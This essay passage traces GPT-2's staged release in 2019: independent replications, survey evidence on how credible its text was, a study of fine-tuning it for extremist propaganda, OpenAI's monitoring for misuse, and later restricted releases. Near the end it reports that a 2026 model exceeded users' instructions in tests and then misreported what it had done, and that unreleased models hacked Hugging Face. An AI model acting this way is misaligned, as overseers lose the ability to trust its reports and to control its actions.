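OpenAI could delay misuse of the full model only as long as nobody else published an equivalent. At first, other developers also withheld large models. In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced GROVER but kept its large versions private. The same month, Hugging Face, a language software company, published a chat program based on GPT-2, discussed the ethics of releasing such models and decided not to release the large one.

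On 6 June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy. He had no funding and had never worked with this kind of model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he says Google's research programme lent him the computing power, including about a week on a cluster he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's. He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. He had already published two smaller models, one of them slightly larger than OpenAI's 355M model, and intended to publish the largest on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

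A week later, on 13 June, Leahy changed his mind and explained why in a post called *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. In an *Addendum*, he reported that his model had turned out to be poor. OpenAI had helped him measure its perplexity properly, and on the LAMBADA test it scored 109, more than twelve times GPT-2's figure and worse than the record GPT-2 had beaten. He now thought his copy was less dangerous than OpenAI's smallest model.

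Leahy insisted that this was not why he was withholding it. He wrote that somebody might use the copy as a shortcut to a better one, and that publishing it "would undermine my overall message either way". He said his main arguments did not depend on how strong the model was. OpenAI had therefore persuaded someone who could have ended its experiment, or at least believed he could.

Leahy's failure also suggests how hard replication was. He had enough hardware and had followed the paper closely, but OpenAI had withheld the training code, and he had to guess at several settings. In the addendum he thought he had found the faults and could easily fix them. In a later note in his code repository, *GPT2*, he wrote that he had been unable to reproduce the full performance and did not know why.

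In August AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, announced a text generator called HAIM and released only a 345-million-parameter version, explaining that this matched the size of the public versions of GROVER and GPT-2. The same month the chipmaker NVIDIA trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times as many as OpenAI's largest. NVIDIA did not publish the weights, but the news made it clear that GPT-2 was no longer at the frontier.

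The most important replication came from Brown University, within days of the 774M release. *OpenGPT-2*, by Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues, released the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a web page where anyone could generate text from it. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students with no experience of language modelling. They put the cost of training at about $50,000 at cloud prices, the same as Howard's February estimate for a month of rented servers, though Google had again provided the computing. They rebuilt WebText from Reddit links, leaving out duplicates, very short texts and Wikipedia.

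The students' copy was not exact, because OpenAI had never published its rules for cleaning the data. They wrote to the GPT-2 researchers several times but did not get the clarification they wanted. They still reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most of the datasets they tried. They gave no other measurements and did not test whether readers found the text as convincing as OpenAI's.

The two students succeeded where Leahy had failed partly because they adapted GROVER's code and kept nearly all its settings. The GROVER researchers had withheld their large models but published working training code, which the students used to replicate GPT-2 in a few months at most. Zhang (2019), in *GPT2-ML*, also built on GROVER's code and published a 1.5-billion-parameter Chinese model. A developer who wants to slow down copying therefore has to consider the training code that it and others publish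 as much as the weights.

In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, along with its weights. By then the public had access to two English models at least as large as the full GPT-2, both released by groups other than OpenAI.

| Date in 2019 | Model | Weights published at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May | GROVER | Smaller versions only |
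| June | Leahy's copy | Two smaller models, up to slightly above 355M |
| August | HAIM | 345M version only |
| August | NVIDIA's 8.3B model | None |
| 20 August | GPT-2 774M | All |
| Late August | OpenGPT-2 | All, 1.5B |
| September | CTRL | All, 1.6B |
| 5 November | GPT-2 1.5B | All |

### Whether waiting still made sense

OpenAI had kept a model of this quality from the public for a little over six months. That was longer than the couple of months Howard had counted on, in good part because other groups held back. According to OpenAI, more than five groups could have published a copy before August. If any of them had done so in April, the delay would have been two months.

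Gokaslan and colleagues thought OpenAI's strategy had depended on replication being difficult, and said they had shown that it wasn't. Like the GROVER researchers, they thought defenders needed the model itself. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. The argument that defenders needed the model is stronger than the claim that replication was easy. Two students did rebuild GPT-2, but they used donated hardware and borrowed code, and a determined amateur with the same donor had already failed. By the autumn the difficulty hardly mattered, because a spammer could download the rebuilt model instead of training one.

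From late August until 5 November, OpenAI withheld its own weights even though a copy already gave people the same ability. A few people who wanted GPT-2 itself may not have known about the copy, or may have trusted it less. Otherwise the delay gave little protection during these ten weeks, and its remaining value was as an exercise. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, did not think staged release was "particularly useful in this case" because the work was so easy to replicate, but she thought it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute, applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Clark answered that AI researchers would one day need historical examples of how to handle dangerous work, and that somebody had to create them.

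In 2020 Leahy, who as a student had withheld his harmless copy of GPT-2, co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that builds and publishes language models. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* defends publishing models like GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, arguing that over 99% of the damage was done when OpenAI published the paper, since "the only secret was that it was possible". The group cites an OpenAI estimate of a six-month lead over replications at best, about what OpenAI had managed with GPT-2. But EleutherAI also wrote that it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, because nobody could know what it might do.

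## November 2019: the full model is released

On 5 November 2019, almost nine months after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI published the weights of the full model. It also published the RoBERTa detector, a model card (a short document on what a model is for and where it fails) and the final version of its report on release strategies, with new studies from Cornell and Middlebury attached. It never published all of WebText, so outsiders had only the sample from May and a list of the 1,000 websites that had contributed most to the full dataset.

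### OpenAI's reasons

In its November post, OpenAI wrote that publishing the weights would help people detect text generated by GPT-2, and that it wanted to give developers of future models an example of a complete staged release. It thought the added risk was small. Readers in a new Cornell survey had found the full model's articles barely more credible than those of the 774M model, which was already public, and OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

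Other groups had released larger language models since August, including Salesforce with CTRL. OpenAI acknowledged this in the post and said it had kept to its original plan anyway to complete the test case.

In the report, Solaiman and colleagues made the stronger argument that secrecy no longer worked. OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions, so motivated people could rebuild the full model even if OpenAI withheld it. They also expected the full model to be useful in the same ways as the smaller ones, such as completing code and correcting grammar.

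Some of OpenAI's findings were reasons not to release the full model. Readers found GPT-2's text convincing, extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda, and detectors did worse on text from larger models. OpenAI said that the Cornell result made it more inclined to release the full model. It did not say how much the propaganda and detection results had made it less inclined to, or why it released the model despite them.

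### How much the full model added

The Cornell survey that OpenAI had cited in August used hand-picked articles. For November, Kreps and McCain skipped this step. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of the same *New York Times* report on the North Korean cargo ship. A program called StoryCleaner removed advertisements and similar unwanted text. For each model, 200 people on Mechanical Turk then read one story each.

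Readers rated how believable, accurate and clear the story was, each on a scale from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added up the three answers, which gives a number from 3 to 12, and rescaled it to run from 1 to 10. That amounts to subtracting 2, so it is easy to work back from the mean score to the average answer:

| Model | Mean score (1 to 10) | Average answer (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 | 2.69 |
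| 774M | 6.72 | 2.91 |
| 1.5B | 6.91 | 2.97 |

The 355M model scored significantly lower than the other two. The gap between the 774M model and the full model was 0.19 points, about the same as one reader in five giving one extra point on one of the three questions, and was not statistically significant.

That doesn't show the two models were equally good. If the scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points, which is plausible on a scale like this, the margin of error on the gap would be about 0.4 points either way. The true difference could then be zero, or nearly as large as the one between the 355M and 774M models. Kreps and McCain presumed the gap would become significant with more readers. OpenAI's post said the increase "seems low", which is about as strong a claim as the survey could support.

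The full model also received more top scores. Nineteen of its 200 readers gave it full marks on all three questions, against 14 for the 774M model, and another 19 and 14 gave scores of 9. Kreps and McCain concluded that the full model's advantage lay mainly in its best stories. This matters if propagandists generate many texts and keep only the best, as OpenAI expected them to. But the evidence is weak, because every reader saw a different story, so a perfect score may reflect a generous reader as much as a good text. Chance could also produce a difference of 38 high scores against 28.

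The survey had other weaknesses. Its only prompt was a single news story, and the *Times* was the fifth most common source in WebText, which probably helped GPT-2. The researchers tested the models one after another, starting with the smallest, so a change in the news or in the people taking surveys could look like an effect of model size. The readers were more often female, Democratic and well educated than Americans in general. Kreps and McCain thought educated readers would catch more errors, in which case the wider public might be easier to fool. This time nobody rated the real article, so the models' scores can't be compared with a score for human writing.

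The readers' comments help explain why the scores were so close. Accuracy varied more between the models than believability or clarity did, but it mattered less to readers. Many noticed mistakes but still rated the story as credible because it seemed plausible. But one reader of a 355M story complained that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some readers suspected "fake news", but none suggested that a machine had written the story. The researchers had asked only what readers had in mind when they judged credibility, so a reader could have doubted that the author was human without saying so.

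OpenAI had said in February that it feared deceptive text in bulk, and this survey is more relevant to that fear than the one with hand-picked articles. It suggests that a propagandist could use the model's output without reading it first and still get text that many people accept. But that was already true of the 774M model, which OpenAI could not take back.

OpenAI's own tests also found no significant differences in gender, racial or religious bias between the two largest models. OpenAI gave each model prompts on topics such as crime and religion, collected at least 100 continuations per prompt and sorted them. With only 100 continuations from each model, it could have missed a difference of 10 percentage points. Both models tended to describe criminals as men and to connect God with Christianity. The full model answered a Bangla prompt in Bangla more often than the smaller model, although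 much of the result was gibberish.

### Middlebury's propaganda models

Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, of the Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre, fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and anarchist writing. They compared the vocabulary and topics of the output and found that each model's text was largely consistent with its ideology, though it occasionally argued the opposing side for a few lines. The detector GROVER identified few of these texts, and the researchers concluded that detecting such propaganda in real time was still unrealistic.

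The study showed that extremists could produce this material, but not that it would persuade or recruit anyone. The centre planned to test later whether experts and ordinary readers could tell it from text written by extremists. The study also didn't compare GPT-2 models of different sizes, so OpenAI couldn't use it to judge how much releasing the full model would add to the risk.

In August, OpenAI had said that a partner's finding could change its plan to publish the full model. Middlebury's result was an obvious candidate, since it demonstrated one of the misuses OpenAI had recruited Middlebury to look for. OpenAI kept to its plan, which is defensible because an extremist group able to fine-tune a model could already download the 774M model or OpenGPT-2.

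### OpenAI's search for misuse

Solaiman and colleagues sorted the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three tiers by skill and resources. People in the lowest tier have little of either, like the trolls who got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages in 2016. People in the middle tier can program well enough to build something harmful, such as a bot that fills forums with spam. The highest tier is made up of advanced persistent threats, the security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, often backed by a state.

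OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate movements. It also consulted security experts and policymakers in defence and intelligence. On the forums, it found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, mostly for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone was writing code to do it. These discussions had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI attributed their interest to the press coverage that followed its February announcement, so its warning had probably attracted some of the people it was worried about. The report also mentions a small number of explicit public plans for misuse, which OpenAI left out of its post.

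Finding no misuse is more reassuring if OpenAI was likely to notice it. As an invented example, suppose there was a 50% chance that spammers were building a tool with GPT-2, and an 80% chance that OpenAI would have noticed if they were. Finding nothing would then reduce the chance that they were building one to 17%. If OpenAI had only a 5% chance of noticing a state's project, finding nothing would reduce a 50% chance that the project existed to 49%. The real difference in visibility was probably also large, because states and criminal organisations do not plan their operations on public forums.

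Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that the most capable adversaries were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2, and that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting that threat. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but didn't name them or describe the experiments' purpose. They concluded only that less skilled groups were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought in February. "No strong evidence of misuse" was therefore a reasonable summary of what OpenAI had found, but readers could infer very little from it about the most capable adversaries.

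Solaiman and colleagues also expected the danger from unskilled users to grow once somebody built an easy interface, as had happened with deepfake apps. In the week of the release, Gizmodo reported that anyone could already use the full model on a website called Talk to Transformer. The site did not make GPT-2 more reliable, however, and the researchers thought it was still difficult to get convincing messages out of the model without close supervision.

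### The reaction in November

Journalists mostly treated the release as the end of a scare. That day, the technology site The Next Web ran the headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019), although its staff had tried the 774M model and been very impressed. The security company Sophos (2019) wrote that OpenAI's algorithm "has been unleashed", then reported that nothing bad had happened so far. *AI deemed 'too dangerous to release' makes it out into the world* (Griffin, 2019) led instead with the warning that extremists could use GPT-2 to produce propaganda.

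Gizmodo found it hard to call the model particularly dangerous in its current form. But it had got GPT-2 to write an "eerily good" fake Federal Communications Commission letter on net neutrality. Zelikman had feared a flood of machine-written comments on that subject, though one good letter doesn't show that a flood would happen. Gizmodo also quoted the researcher Delip Rao, who had told The Verge, probably in February, that people had used the words "too dangerous" casually and that OpenAI hadn't spent enough time proving the danger. After nine months of research, OpenAI had partly addressed this complaint with surveys and a propaganda study, but it still had no case of anyone doing harm with GPT-2.

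### Later uses of the precedent

OpenAI did not repeat the process with GPT-2's successor. In 2020 it kept the weights of GPT-3 private and let customers use the model through an API, a connection between their software and OpenAI's computers. This allowed OpenAI to monitor customers' use and cut off their access. Its next open-weight language models, which anyone can download, came out in August 2025 under the name gpt-oss, after OpenAI postponed the release in July for more safety tests. The OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) records Altman's point that weights cannot be retracted after publication. Yet OpenAI published both sizes of gpt-oss on the same day, rather than releasing the smaller one first to learn about the larger.

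*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman, the 2019 report's lead author, distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and places staged release next to fully closed. Few developers chose staged release. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the industry decided to test its models, add safeguards and then release them rather than hold them back.

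In April 2026, Anthropic again held back a model, restricting Claude Mythos Preview, which was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to roughly 50 organisations. They included Microsoft, Apple and other companies whose software much of the world relies on (Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, 2026). Clark, who had co-written the GPT-2 announcement, was by then at Anthropic. The plan resembled OpenAI's 2019 partnerships, but while OpenAI's partners had only studied the risk, Anthropic's were supposed to repair their own products before attackers could use such a model.

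The Decoder considers GPT-2 a useful precedent because it established that a laboratory doesn't have to release everything it builds. It also thinks Anthropic had much better evidence than OpenAI. Mythos had found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and in a test on Firefox it produced 181 working attacks where the previous model had managed two. A program's maintainers can check whether a reported flaw is real, but nobody could check OpenAI's prediction of a flood of fake news in the same way.

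Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, sees a publicity routine that began with GPT-2. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he complains that Anthropic called its model too dangerous to release, got press attention, and then added some guardrails and sold it to anyone who would pay. Companies do benefit from such warnings, and outsiders can't easily tell when a danger has passed. But a later release doesn't prove that the warning was false, because a temporary restriction is meant to allow time for repairs and safeguards. Marcus would need to show that the partners fixed little in the meantime, or that the guardrails didn't work.

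OpenAI restricted other releases in 2026, though it did not always choose who got access. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that in June, after a request from the Trump administration, the company limited a new model to customers the US government had cleared. In September it released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and soon afterwards to paying customers, but kept the strongest cybersecurity functions for trusted testers (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI staged these releases by user and function, rather than by model size as it had with GPT-2.

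On 28 September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems told Beaumont (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026) that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In tests it could go beyond a user's instructions and then misreport what it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI feared what the model might do without being asked, rather than what people would do with it, as with GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI published the safety report for Astra's replacement, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), seven weeks after the delay was announced.

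Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, welcomed OpenAI's halt to the rollout but said such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). The same objection applies to GPT-2, because OpenAI set vague conditions for publishing the full model in 2019 and decided for itself that it had met them.

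Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November 2026 many employees at the two companies doubted that their employers could ever safely release some of their unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Keeping GPT-2 internal did more or less make it safe, since it could only write text when someone ran it. But according to Mills, unreleased models hacked Hugging Face in 2026.
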